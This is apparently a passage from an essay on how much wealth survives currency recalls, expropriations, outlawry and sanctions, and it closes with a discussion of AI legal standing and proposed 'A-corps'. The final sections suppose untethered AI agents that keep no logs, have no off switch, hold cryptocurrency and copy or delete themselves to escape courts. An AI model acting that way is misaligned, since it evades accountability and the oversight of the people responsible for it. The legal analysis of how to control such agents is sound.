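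The missing 0.7% must also include notes that people had lost or forgotten, so holders of illicit cash let very little of it expire. There may have been less illicit cash than the government believed, because people with large illegal fortunes had already bought land or gold. Some holders may have deposited their own notes and hoped that the tax office would never ask. Others probably found people to deposit for them. A holder with Rs 10 million could have divided it among 200 people, each depositing Rs 50,000, and a shopkeeper could have banked old notes as if they were ordinary takings. The return figure alone can't show which of these explanations are right. But if illicit cash was anywhere near as common as the government thought, its holders must have found ways to deposit nearly all of it.

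The evidence is clearer from Russia, which recalled roubles under Boris Yeltsin in 1993. Green Left's *Rouble fiasco to rebound on Yeltsin?* reports that richer neighbours paid pensioners to stand in line and exchange old notes for them.

The Reserve Bank counted the returned notes at face value, so its total doesn't show what the original owners paid to have them deposited. The man with 100 in hidden notes would accept a discount of up to 40%, since that is what he expects to lose by depositing them himself. Someone who would go to prison if he appeared in person might accept 90%. A holder can therefore lose much of his money even when every note is returned, and his loss goes to the front instead of the state. In the rule for surviving purchasing power, this loss would count as a liquidation discount, d, while k, the share of his wealth he could reach, would stay close to 1.

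### What the shortage cost India

To keep the plan secret, the government had printed few new notes in advance. Usable currency fell by 75% overnight and recovered over several months. People left work to queue at banks, and KCUR (2019) describes businesses collapsing because their customers could not pay.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured the damage by comparing districts, using a household employment survey and satellite measurements of light at night because official statistics miss much of India's informal economy. New notes reached some districts much sooner than others, for reasons that appear to have had little to do with the local economy, so the shortage probably caused any additional fall in activity in districts with few new notes. The districts at the tenth and ninetieth percentiles differed by about 50 percentage points in how much of their currency had been replaced, but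 by only about 4 points in output. Many people had switched to cards or electronic wallets, and some may have bought on credit or persuaded shops to take old notes.

Adding up the effects across districts, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that economic activity in November and December was at least 3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, which cut growth for the quarter by at least 2 points. The effects faded over the next few months.

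The state itself gained little. The unreturned notes reduced the Reserve Bank's debts by at most Rs 107 billion. NDTV reports that the bank's printing bill rose from Rs 34 billion in the year before the reform to almost Rs 80 billion in the year of the reform, and was still Rs 49 billion the year after. The extra printing over those two years cost more than half of what the state gained.

### Three days in the Soviet Union

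The Soviet government gave people much less time. In January 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev voided the 50- and 100-rouble notes, which made up more than a third of the country's cash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Ruble Notes Withdrawn in War on Black Market*, people had three days to exchange up to 1,000 roubles, and had to persuade a committee of their co-workers that even this amount was legal income. Anyone with more had to satisfy a commission that included tax collectors, police investigators and KGB officers. The 1,000-rouble limit was about three and a half months' pay for a factory worker, or $40 to $50 at the street rate. According to *Time*, pensioners could exchange only up to 200 roubles.

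Savers with bank accounts were also affected, because the government limited cash withdrawals to 500 roubles a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Withdrawal of Ruble Sparks a Panic* describes crowds besieging savings banks and people trying to sell each other wads of notes.

The planners hoped to remove about 30 billion roubles from circulation. Estimates of the amount removed range from 6 to 12 billion, and the state soon issued far more than that in new money. Rich dealers reportedly exchanged their notes through unofficial channels. The deadline was harder on people who were away, such as sailors, fishermen and oil workers, and officials had to extend it for some of them. Middle-class families with several thousand roubles at home were also badly exposed, because they had more than the limit but probably lacked a dealer's connections.

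### North Korea's attack on private traders

North Korea announced its reform on 30 November 2009. *Dollarization in North Korea* (Mun and Jung, 2017) reports that each household had one week to exchange up to 100,000 old won in cash, at 100 old won to one new won. North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK revalues currency* values 100,000 old won at $30 to $40 on the black market. Bank savings converted at 10 to 1, and wages at 1 to 1. A worker who earned 3,000 old won a month would now earn 3,000 new won, while a trader's 3,000 old won in cash would become 30 new won.

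Accounts of what happened next differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea admits drastic currency reform, is silent on protests* reports that, after protests, people could exchange cash above the limit at 1,000 to 1. According to East Asia Forum (2010), the limit rose to 500,000 won per person, worth $200 or less. A trader with a million old won would have kept 10% of her cash under the original limit, 19% under the Monitor's account and 50% under East Asia Forum's, before any inflation.

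Inflation then destroyed much of what was left. Mun and Jung report that in 2010 the won fell against the dollar at a monthly rate of more than 80%, and the price of rice rose at a monthly rate of more than 50%.

The losses fell mainly on private traders, as the government apparently intended. *The Winter of Their Discontent* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) cites a central bank official who said the reform was meant to curb private trade. *Money in Socialist Economies* (Frank, 2010) adds that corrupt officials also lost, because trade and corruption were the two ways to accumulate a fortune in won. One trader, surnamed Jeon, told the Arizona Daily Star that her money "was all gone". On the day of the announcement, some city residents reportedly passed their losses on by rushing into the countryside to buy food from farmers who hadn't heard the news. They paid up to 30,000 won, or about $10, for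 a bowl of rice.

People who held foreign money lost far less. Mun and Jung surveyed 231 refugees, of whom 118 had held cash savings. In 2009, before the reform, about 63% of these savers' household cash by value was already in foreign currency, and in 2010 it was 99%. The average household's share rose from 39% to 67%. But the yearly samples were small, and that average was 69% in 2006, so the reform may not explain the whole increase. Most respondents also came from provinces bordering China, where yuan were easier to get.

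A month after the exchange, the government also banned the use of foreign currency, but the ban did not last. By September 2010, traders in Pyongyang were setting prices in dollars, according to NK Brief's *North Korea's Dependence on Foreign Currency Increases* (2010).

### How much a holder can save

The limits on exchange largely determined how many helpers a rich holder needed. In India, someone who had $100,000 in old notes and couldn't explain where any of it came from could have used about 130 people without verified identities, and he had more than seven weeks to find them. In the Soviet Union, he would have needed at least 2,000 people in three days, and each would have had to convince a committee of co-workers. Under North Korea's original limit, he would have needed at least 2,500 households in a week. A low limit and a short window are therefore effective against a large fortune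 unless its owner can bribe the officials running the exchange. They are also hard on honest savers, who are less likely to know officials they can bribe.

Checking identities helps the state only if it can also work out who owns the money each person brings. A bank clerk in India could confirm a depositor's name without learning that the notes belonged to the depositor's employer. The Soviet committees asked where the money came from, which was more useful, but establishing this properly for millions of people would have taken much longer than three days. The special commissions for larger sums were still working at the end of March.

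A gold coin keeps its value abroad, so the United States had to guard its borders against gold going out. A voided note is of little use to a foreign holder unless he can get it to a bank in the issuing country in time, so Soviet customs officers watched for people bringing back an estimated 7 billion roubles in large notes. Someone who expects a recall therefore has good reason to hold gold or another country's currency instead of his own state's notes.

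The state also has to consider the harm to everyone else. The American recall did little such harm because the banks paid out other currency at once. Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program* reports that economic historians now think the wider gold policy sped up recovery, though critics at the time called it immoral and predicted it would delay recovery. India had no comparable stock of replacement notes ready. In North Korea the reform disrupted the markets that supplied much of the country's food, and Frank thinks the state had not prepared to replace them. A government might accept such harm to attack a whole black market, but it would be unlikely to do so to reach one person's hidden banknotes.

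## How much wealth survived when states set out to take it?

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917 and immediately abolished private ownership of the landed estates, without compensation. In December they nationalised the banks and ordered owners of safe-deposit boxes to come and open them, so that officials could take any gold coin and bullion. By the end of June 1918 they had also decreed the nationalisation of large-scale industry. A factory owner who went into exile lost his factory but could save what he already had abroad and perhaps some jewellery.

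In February 1918 the new government also annulled the debts of the tsarist state. It gave Russians with small holdings of domestic bonds some compensation but made no exception for foreign creditors. The Bolsheviks could not seize a Russian bond from a French saver's desk, but they did not need to, because they could refuse to pay it.

Foreign bondholders eventually recovered a little. In 1986 the Soviet Union settled with Britain, which paid British claimants out of tsarist money frozen in London. Russia settled with France a decade later for $400 million, a small fraction of what French bondholders claimed. At a discount rate of 5% a year, even full repayment of a bond's face value after 79 years, without interest, would have been worth only about 2% of that sum at the start of the period.

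### The price of leaving Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany left a much more detailed record of how wealth shrinks as hostility grows. Until 1938 the state took Jewish wealth mainly by charging people who emigrated, and it raised the charge in steps.

The Nazi government took emigrants' wealth through a tax and currency controls that an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to stop capital from leaving the country. The historian Susanne Meinl describes both in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Confiscation of Jewish Property in Europe, 1933–1945* (2003). The Reich Flight Tax took 25% of the taxable property of emigrants who had more than 200,000 Reichsmarks or earned more than 20,000 a year. In May 1934 the Nazi government lowered these thresholds to 50,000 and 10,000, so many middle-class families had to pay. The currency controls required emigrants to deposit what remained in a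 blocked account at the Deutsche Golddiskontbank, a subsidiary of the central bank. The Golddiskontbank kept a large share and paid out the rest in foreign currency.

The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl (2019), in *Fiscal Destruction*, instead estimated the combined loss from statistics on how much foreign currency the authorities released against all blocked claims, including payments on Germany's foreign debts. The table shows what remained of 100 marks for someone who owed the flight tax, first using the deductions Meinl reports and then Ritschl's estimates, which stop in 1937.

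| Year | Bank's deduction | Left after tax and deduction | Left on Ritschl's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 1935 | 68% from June | 24 | 26 |
| 1936 | 81% from October | 14 | 14 |
| 1937 | 81% | 14 | 7.50 |
| 1938 | 90% from June | 7.50 | – |
| 1939 | 96% from September | 3 | – |

In the rule for surviving purchasing power, the flight tax reduces k, the share of wealth the holder can reach, to 0.75. The bank's deduction is the liquidation discount, d. No exclusion premium applies, because an emigrant in London or New York paid the same prices as everyone else. The flight tax rate never changed, so the rising discount accounts for the whole fall from 60 marks to 3.

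The two series agree closely until 1937, but the dates are less certain than they appear in the table. Ritschl also quotes figures from the historian Frank Bajohr in which the deduction was already 65% in 1934, so the sharpest fall may have come up to a year sooner. Ritschl's own estimates assume that Jewish emigrants received their fair share of the available foreign currency, an assumption he considers clearly unjustified, so many of them probably kept less than he estimates.

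In 1939, a Frau Hess of Frankfurt sold securities for 10,117.50 marks and received $243.50 in her American account, about 6% of their value. Around the time of the 1936 Olympics, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *5 Million Marks Exported in Week by Reich Jews at 73 Loss* reported that bankers put the loss on that week's transfers at 73%. The government allowed the transfers because it profited so much from them.

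Until October 1937, emigrants with small savings could keep a larger share of them, because each could transfer up to 8,000 marks at a loss of 50%. Someone with only 8,000 marks owed no flight tax unless he had a high income, so he could arrive with the equivalent of 4,000. A family with 100,000 marks kept about a seventh of most of its money.

### What the transfer rate leaves out

The table starts with money in a bank account, but much of a family's wealth was in houses, businesses and furniture, which the family had to sell first. Early in the Nazi period, buyers sometimes paid a fair price. Later they rarely did, and officials checked that buyers paid nothing for the goodwill of a Jewish business.

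The flight tax made forced sales worse, because officials calculated it on what a property would fetch under normal conditions. Suppose a family had a house worth 100,000 marks and could get only 60,000 for it in the summer of 1938. They would still have owed 25,000 in flight tax, which left 35,000, and the bank would have paid out the equivalent of 3,500. The family would have kept 3.5% of the house's value, less than half of what the table suggests.

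Money left in Germany was not safe either. From December 1936, the currency offices could restrict the property of anyone they suspected of planning to emigrate, and they later applied these restrictions to Jews automatically. Anyone restricted this way needed permission to pay rent or give money to a relative. Otto Heilbrunn left Frankfurt in 1939 with an official certificate that he owed no tax. The next year the tax office demanded 13,000 marks in tax for 1934 to 1937, and his bank had to hand over everything in his account.

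Emigrants to Palestine could get a better rate under the Haavara Agreement, which Zionist organisations had reached with the German government in 1933. An emigrant paid marks into an account in Germany, importers used them to buy German goods for sale in Palestine, and the emigrant received local currency from the proceeds. Germany gave up goods instead of scarce foreign currency, which helps explain why it offered better terms. But the arrangement helped only those who could get into Palestine. It may also explain why, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, most of the 12 million marks that Bavarian Jews had moved abroad by the start of 1936 went there.

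### Why staying could look cheaper

Ritschl's figures suggest one reason why wealthy families did not all leave in 1934, even though leaving became more expensive every year. He estimates that people who paid the flight tax between 1933 and 1937 owned about 1 billion marks and had to give up or leave behind 77% of it. Until 1938, Jews who stayed faced no comparable special tax on their property. In purely financial terms, a family that expected the persecution to ease could save most of its wealth by waiting. Many people also could not leave because no country would give them a visa.

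In 1938 the German state targeted the wealth of Jews who had stayed. A decree in April required Jews with more than 5,000 marks in assets to register them. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government imposed a 20% levy on the registered assets, payable in four instalments. Because the owners had declared these assets themselves, it was hard for them to claim they owned less. A fifth instalment, added in October 1939, brought the levy to 25%. It raised 1.1 billion marks in total.

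The flight tax raised 342.6 million marks in the fiscal year 1938–39, more than four times the previous year's total, partly because Germany had annexed Austria in March 1938. Pammer estimates in *Inequality within a minority* that the Nazis regarded about 190,000 people in Vienna as Jewish, or 11% of the city's population. Few of them had any reason to transfer money through Berlin while Austria was independent. By June, the deduction on such transfers was already 90%.

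About 58% of the 4.5 billion marks that Jews in Germany proper had registered ended up with the state, according to VoxEU's *Fiscal destruction*, which draws on Ritschl's research. Many owners had lost their livelihoods and had to spend part of the other 42% on living expenses, and private buyers took much of what remained by paying far less than it was worth. In October 1941 the regime banned emigration. A decree the following month confiscated the property of Jews who had left Germany and of those the regime was deporting, most of whom it murdered. Anyone who could still get out in 1938 was far better off leaving, even with only 7.5% of their fortune.

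How much of German Jews' wealth had gone before the 1938 registration depends on how much they had in 1933, and estimates of that differ widely. The economist Helen Junz, whose work Ritschl reviews, worked backwards from the 1938 returns. She estimated their net wealth at no less than 8 billion marks in 1933 and 4.3 billion in 1938, which implies that they lost or took abroad almost half of it. Ritschl thinks her 1933 figure is too high and prefers 5.5 to 6.5 billion for the mid-1930s. On his figures, about a fifth to a third had gone by 1938. They disagree mostly about how much value property had already lost through boycotts and forced sales, which left few traces in tax records.

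The tax records also contain little information about ordinary families, because people with small savings paid no flight tax. A single fortune could account for much of a year's revenue. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazis Exacted 70000000 Flight Tax in 4 Years* (1937), one Jewish family paid $6.4 million of the $15 million that the tax raised in 1934–35.

### Things that people could carry

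An emigrant who stood to lose 90% on a transfer had a strong reason to buy goods he could take with him, so the government taxed such goods heavily. Meinl reports that emigrants usually had to pay three times the original price to export valuable items such as cameras and medical equipment.

Even so, a camera could be a better choice than a bank transfer. Suppose an emigrant bought one for 100 marks and paid a 300-mark export fee. If he sold it abroad for the equivalent of 100 marks, he kept a quarter of his money. If he got only half that price, he kept 12.5%, still more than the 10% the bank paid after June 1938. Ordinary belongings were better still. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazi Restrictions Special Taxes Strip Jews of Wealth* describes a 100% tax on belongings bought after 1933, at a time when the bank paid 6.5% for blocked marks. A 100-mark winter coat therefore cost 200 marks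 in all, and the emigrant would otherwise have had to buy one when he arrived. But a family could use only so many coats, and they had to give two weeks' notice of their departure so that officials could inspect their luggage.

Jewels hold far more value in a small space, and a family could try to smuggle them out without paying a fee. But customs officers knew where to look, and neighbours, salesmen and even tax advisers informed on emigrants. German officials at the Swiss border took the jewels of a man named Brinkmann. Anyone caught smuggling could go to prison and lose the chance to emigrate.

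The cattle trader Salli Steinfeld succeeded because he had help. The Steinfelds had lent books to the mayor of his village, a prominent Nazi named Heinrich Haupt, when Haupt was a poor student. When they were ready to leave, Haupt used their remaining money to buy diamonds, camera lenses and black-market dollars. He helped them hide the diamonds and lenses in their shipping container and sent the customs officer away after a brief look. Haupt was a front in the sense used here. The family had reasons to trust him that had nothing to do with a fee, and few emigrants had such a friend.

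Deposits in foreign banks were easier to hide than diamonds, but they were still claims. German law required residents to declare their foreign assets and offer them to the central bank on demand, and a court could confiscate everything an offender owned. After Germany occupied its western neighbours, special currency squads searched there for the accounts and securities of Jews who had fled, but they could not reach deposits in New York. The best time to open a foreign account was before the authorities were watching, and some people refused to break the law even when they could. Robert Goldmann, whose family later escaped to the United States, remembered his mother insisting that his father reverse an illegal transfer he had made.

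Officials could not confiscate an education, but it took years to acquire, so a family with only months to prepare could not get one in time. An education could also lose much of its value abroad. A surgeon can use his knowledge in any country, though he may need a new licence, but a German lawyer's knowledge of German law is much less useful elsewhere. A skill also earns money only if somebody will pay for it. The Nazis barred Jews from one profession after another, so many could use their professional skills again only after they had emigrated.

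### Does losing property make people invest in education?

People who have lost their property may put their money into something nobody can take. Sascha Becker and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in Poland in *Forced Migration and Human Capital*. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union kept Poland's eastern borderlands, and the Poles who lived there had to leave their land and houses behind. Many moved to western territories Poland had gained from Germany.

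Becker and colleagues compared descendants of the uprooted families with other Poles, including descendants of people who had moved to the same western territories by choice. Descendants of the uprooted families have about one more year of schooling on average, although their families had been no better educated before the war. They also have higher hopes for their children's education and own fewer possessions than others who could afford the same things. This suggests that the families' preferences changed, and that they did not pursue education only to earn a living without land.

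The education came too late to save anything the families had owned in 1945, but it could protect their children and grandchildren against another expropriation if they could work somewhere else.

### The families of American slaveholders

Two other studies examine whether families recover after losing most of their wealth. The American one is about slaveholders. Before the Civil War, about half of the white South's wealth was legal ownership of other people. Emancipation ended that ownership, and slaveholders received no compensation except in Washington, D.C. Few forms of wealth have depended so completely on state enforcement, since the people whom slaveholders claimed to own had every reason to leave.

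Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white Southern men who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Because the census is hard to match with the separate lists of slaveholders, they mainly compared men within each county whose surnames were common among large slaveholders with men whose surnames were not. They followed the families through the censuses of 1870, 1900 and 1940.

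Among men at the 95th percentile of wealth, those with slaveholding surnames had about 15% less wealth in 1870 than others who had been just as rich. But many men in both groups owned slaves, so the comparison understates the loss. Adjusting for this, Ager and colleagues estimate that slaveholders had about 38% less wealth than non-slaveholders who had been equally wealthy at the start.

By 1900 the sons showed no such gap, and in the richest families they were slightly ahead. The grandsons of likely slaveholders were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school than the grandsons of equally wealthy men. The version published in the *American Economic Review*, *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021), is more cautious, reporting that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons converged with their peers.

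Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited business talent explains the recovery. Slaveholders' sons also recovered in towns, where their fathers' peers included merchants and manufacturers who presumably had as much business sense as slaveholders. The researchers think it more likely that slaveholding families helped each other. Local histories describe former planters using their connections to set up their sons in trade and textile mills, and the sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families.

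The evidence on marriage is rather weak, because the 1900 census doesn't name a wife's father. Ager and colleagues inferred his wealth from her first name, birthplace and age. The sons' recovery is also an estimate, since no census after 1870 asked about wealth. The researchers assigned each son the typical wealth of people with the same occupation in the same area, so a planter's son who farmed heavily mortgaged land would look as rich as his neighbours. In 1870, when the census still asked about wealth, the measure did show a similar loss for the fathers, which is some reassurance.

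The families had also kept much of their property, since the government took only one kind. Congress never carried out the proposals to redistribute Confederate land, so most planters kept theirs, and Southern states soon passed laws that restricted the movement of freed people and gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops. The sons recovered only relative to other white Southerners. Their fathers had fallen behind Northerners who had been equally rich, and about a quarter of that gap remained between the sons in 1900.

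Ager and colleagues could match only about one man in five from 1860 to a later census. They had to leave out men who gave only an initial, and they often couldn't tell apart men with common names. Fathers who died in the war couldn't be matched to the 1870 census. The matched men were on average 6 percentile points richer in 1860 than the unmatched men. Reweighting the sample to resemble the whole population left the results much the same, but it can't correct for differences that the census didn't record, such as whether a family fell apart after the war.

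### China's pre-revolutionary elite

The Chinese Communists went much further than Congress. They took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976) they tried to stop educated families from passing on their advantages. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combined archival records from before the revolution with modern household surveys and censuses to see whether these policies had worked.

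For a generation, differences in wealth and education between the old elite and everyone else largely disappeared. But the grandchildren of the elite now earn 17% more than other people, or about 16% according to a later draft. The families could not have passed on much land or money, so they must have passed on something else, such as attitudes to education or work, or family connections.

This is stronger evidence than the Southern case that families can keep an advantage without keeping their property, but it is much weaker evidence that purchasing power survived. A landlord who lost his fields in 1950 could not buy anything with his grandchild's future salary, and the grandchild earned that salary only after the state had allowed private business again and stopped punishing people for their class origins.

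The surveys also miss people who left no descendants in China. Some landlords died in the land reform, and other wealthy families fled to Hong Kong or Taiwan. The surveys may understate how much the elite could preserve if the richest families were the most likely to flee, or overstate it if the families with the fewest friends were the most likely to die out.

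## What can a holder do after losing legal standing?

The states in the last section mostly targeted property. A state can also take away a person's legal standing, which here means the ability to own things, make binding contracts and bring cases to court. Someone without legal standing may still have money, but no court will help him if others refuse to honour his claims.

### Outlaws in medieval England

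In thirteenth-century England, a man suspected of a felony often fled before he could be arrested. The sheriff then called for him at successive meetings of the county court, and if he had not appeared by the fifth, the court outlawed him. The king took his goods and held his land for a year and a day, then the land went to the lord he had held it from. Anyone who knowingly sheltered him also committed a felony.

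In early times anyone could kill an outlaw on sight. By the eighteenth century, according to William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, killing him was murder unless it happened during an attempt to arrest him. He still could not sue anyone who wronged him, though others could generally sue him.

Suppose a merchant has goods worth 100, is owed 60 and owes 40, so his net worth is 120. Once he is outlawed, the king owns the goods and can collect the 60, but the merchant still owes the 40. In the rule for surviving purchasing power, k is zero, but that understates his loss because the rule ignores debts. He may have escaped with some coins, but he has no legal remedy if an innkeeper takes them and then refuses him a bed.

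Courts mainly used outlawry against people they had failed to catch. Frederick Pollock and Frederic William Maitland report in *The History of English Law* (1895) that royal justices in Northumberland heard of 77 murders in 1256. Four murderers were hanged and 72 outlawed. Court rolls seldom record what happened to outlaws afterwards, so nobody can say with much confidence how many the authorities eventually caught. Sellers would have had no reason to refuse money from an outlaw who walked to another county and gave a false name.

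Outlaws with powerful friends could do much better. Eustace Folville, from a gentry family in Leicestershire, took part in the killing of a senior royal official, Roger Bellers, in 1326. The courts outlawed him, but he had a pardon by the following year. In 1332 his gang kidnapped a royal judge and released him for 1,300 marks. The gang also had paying customers, including members of two religious houses who gave them £20 to destroy a rival's watermill. Eustace later fought for the king, received another pardon and kept his freedom until he died, but officers beheaded his brother Richard, a parish priest, outside Richard's church.

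The Folvilles were hardly typical, since most outlaws had no relatives among the local gentry. But from the 1290s English kings also pardoned felons who served in their armies, so poorer outlaws could earn a pardon this way even though their money was useless in court.

### Attainder and civil death

Attainder was the legal condition of someone sentenced to death or outlawed for treason or felony. Parliament could also impose it by statute without a trial. The attainted person forfeited his property, and the law treated his blood as "corrupted", so nobody could inherit from him or through him. If his father died owning land, it could not pass through him to his son. Giving property to a child after committing the crime seldom helped, because the forfeiture of land reached back to the date of the offence.

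Attainder was often temporary in practice. The historian J. R. Lander studied the attainders of 1453 to 1509, when rival families fought over the English crown, and found that well over half were eventually reversed. Kings needed the support of the families they had ruined, and could win that support by restoring their land.

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder. It also says that an attainder for treason may not corrupt the blood or cause any forfeiture that outlasts the traitor's life. In *Bigelow v. Forrest* (1869), the Supreme Court held that a buyer of land confiscated from a Confederate naval officer could keep it only until the officer died. The land then went to the officer's son.

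Civil death applied a similar idea to prisoners. New York began treating people with life sentences as civilly dead in the late eighteenth century. Its highest court held in *Avery v. Everett* (1888) that such a prisoner still owned his property, but he couldn't go to court to protect it. He couldn't sue a tenant for unpaid rent, for example, though a roofer he owed could sue him. New York restored prisoners' right to sue in the 1970s, but its statute still calls people serving life sentences civilly dead.

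Rhode Island's version lasted until 2022. A 1909 law treated people serving life sentences there as dead with respect to property and all civil rights. Two of them sued over injuries suffered in prison, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it denied them access to the courts.

### What a sanctions listing forbids

Being on the American sanctions list is probably the nearest modern equivalent to outlawry. A listed person still legally owns his property but can't use any of it that the United States can reach.

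In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions over efforts by the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, to prosecute Americans or citizens of American allies that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, at the same time, followed by four judges in June and two more judges and two deputy prosecutors in August. The United States uses such measures more often against policymakers from hostile states than against judges, according to TRT World's *US slaps sanctions on four ICC judges over Israel, US cases*. By August 2026, when the government added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, it had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*.

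A listing blocks any of the person's property that is in the United States or held by an American person or firm. The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that Americans need a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control to give the listed party money, goods or services, or to receive them from it. The rules also forbid payments that merely pass through the United States. An American who wilfully breaks these rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

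The rules cover some fronts. If listed people together own at least 50% of a company, the company is blocked even if its name is not on the list. A listed judge therefore can't get around her listing by opening an account for a company she owns. If a friend owns the company outright, the 50% rule doesn't apply, but he risks being listed himself if he supports her.

### How refusal spreads beyond the law

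A Dutch bank with no American customers is not necessarily bound by American sanctions. But it probably needs a correspondent bank in New York to make dollar payments, and losing that correspondent would cost it far more than losing one judge as a customer. Like the baker who risked a fine for serving a fugitive, it would be risking a large penalty for a small profit. If her account earns the bank €200 a year and trouble over her would cost it €20 million, the bank does better to close the account if the chance of that trouble is above 0.001% a year.

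Realtid's *Stängda konton*, a Swedish report that draws on Al Jazeera and Middle East Eye, describes European banks closing accounts and stopping payments based on their own assessment of the risk. The underlying reason, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on ICC President Tomoko Akane*, is that almost all banks operating internationally have close ties to the American financial system.

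Officials lost other services too. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. "Your whole world is restricted," she told the Associated Press. Realtid reports that Amazon, Google and Expedia closed or restricted accounts, and that the sanctions affected officials' health insurance even though they had paid their premiums. A cancelled insurance policy is one-sided in somewhat the same way as outlawry, because the insurer has already been paid but the customer may get no treatment.

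The Associated Press reports that losing basic financial services can make even a trip to the grocery store difficult. The difficulty is mainly one of payment, since a shop in The Hague that takes cash has no reason to refuse a judge's euro notes and probably wouldn't recognise her. But her salary normally goes to a bank, so she needs one that will keep her account open and let her withdraw cash. She can then make small purchases fairly easily, but may be unable to book a hotel online or renew an insurance policy.

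The officials' experience also shows that public support does little for customers whose bank is afraid to serve them. The judges lost their cards even though the Netherlands and most of Europe support them and believe they did nothing wrong. A medieval outlaw, by contrast, could live well if the local gentry protected him.

### Getting off the list

A listed person has remedies that an outlaw lacked. She can ask the Treasury to remove her name or to license a particular payment, and existing rules let her pay lawyers with money from outside the United States. She can also sue the government that listed her. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges were doing so in October 2026 and also want the courts to overturn the presidential order. Human Rights Watch and three other groups filed a separate challenge in New York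 in August. SABC News' *US sanctions ICC president, senior legal official* also mentions cases in Washington.

These cases did not stop the campaign, and on 9 October the government listed the court itself. The National Law Review reports that four general licences still allow some dealings related to operations, computer services, pensions and certain detainees. The broadest expires on 7 April 2027. The court's employees are not automatically listed, but a bank that was already nervous about the court's judges now has to consider everyone the court pays.

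Europe could respond with its blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister calling it the "nuclear option". He said the Netherlands was in talks with the European Commission to ensure it could take effect quickly if needed. Banks would then risk a European penalty for complying with the sanctions and an American one for ignoring them. The statute might not restore many accounts, because a bank can usually find a commercial reason to drop a customer and may still fear the American penalty more.

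Politics may offer the best chance of relief, as it did for attainted families. Trump sanctioned an earlier ICC prosecutor during his first term, and the Biden administration lifted those sanctions. A listed official with enough cash savings, or with a family able to pay the bills, can wait for the next government unless they need an expensive operation this year.

### AI systems have no standing to lose

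An AI system has no legal personality today, so it cannot own a bank account, sign an enforceable contract or appear in court. By law, whatever it earns belongs to a person or a firm. If it pays someone to hold $100,000 in his own name and he keeps the money, the AI, like an outlaw, cannot sue to get it back.

Nobody can sue an AI, although creditors could sue an outlaw. A victim has to find a human or a company to hold responsible, and there may be none that a court can reach. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Its creator may be dead or in North Korea, or may have released it on purpose. Platforms already offer agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch and hold cryptocurrency.

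Lawmakers disagree about whether to change this. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, but the European Commission shelved the idea. Legislators in several American states have introduced bills that would explicitly deny AI legal personality, but President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026 that AI agents should be able to own and manage corporations. Existing law may also contain a loophole. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, put software in charge of it and then have every human member withdraw, though other scholars dispute this.

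### Corporations run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The main purpose of A-corps is to work out which AI did what. An AI can copy itself seventeen times for one task and delete the copies an hour later, so a court that wanted to punish it would struggle to find it. An A-corp would give the court something lasting to punish. Its human owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A seller would check each permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Anything an AI did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's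 act, even if the A-corp blamed a rogue copy.

The threat of losing property is supposed to deter the A-corp from misconduct. An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and computing power costs money. If the A-corp commits fraud, a court can take its assets, leaving the AIs that run it with less to spend on their goals. An AI doesn't have to feel fear for this to work, as long as it plans well enough to avoid losing resources it needs.

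Arbel and colleagues doubt that sellers would check registrations voluntarily, because some would prefer not to know whom they were serving. They therefore want the law to require registration for AIs that deal with the public, and to require businesses to verify it. Penalties for failing to check might include joint liability. An unregistered AI would be "effectively unbanked", and a seller of computing power would give up legal protection by dealing with it. Like the old penalties for sheltering outlaws, the rule targets helpers, and it would be weak in the same way wherever a helper thought nobody would find out.

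An A-corp would also give its AI managers less than ordinary ownership. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the human owner could take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that an owner might let productive AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But that would be the owner's choice, and the owner could legally take everything from an AI that had worked for years to build up its A-corp.

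### Does having something to lose make an agent behave?

Pearson examines the case for letting untethered agents hold assets, or even requiring them to. An agent with assets has a reason to avoid fines and to protect a reputation that helps it earn more. If it causes harm, its assets can be used to compensate the victims.

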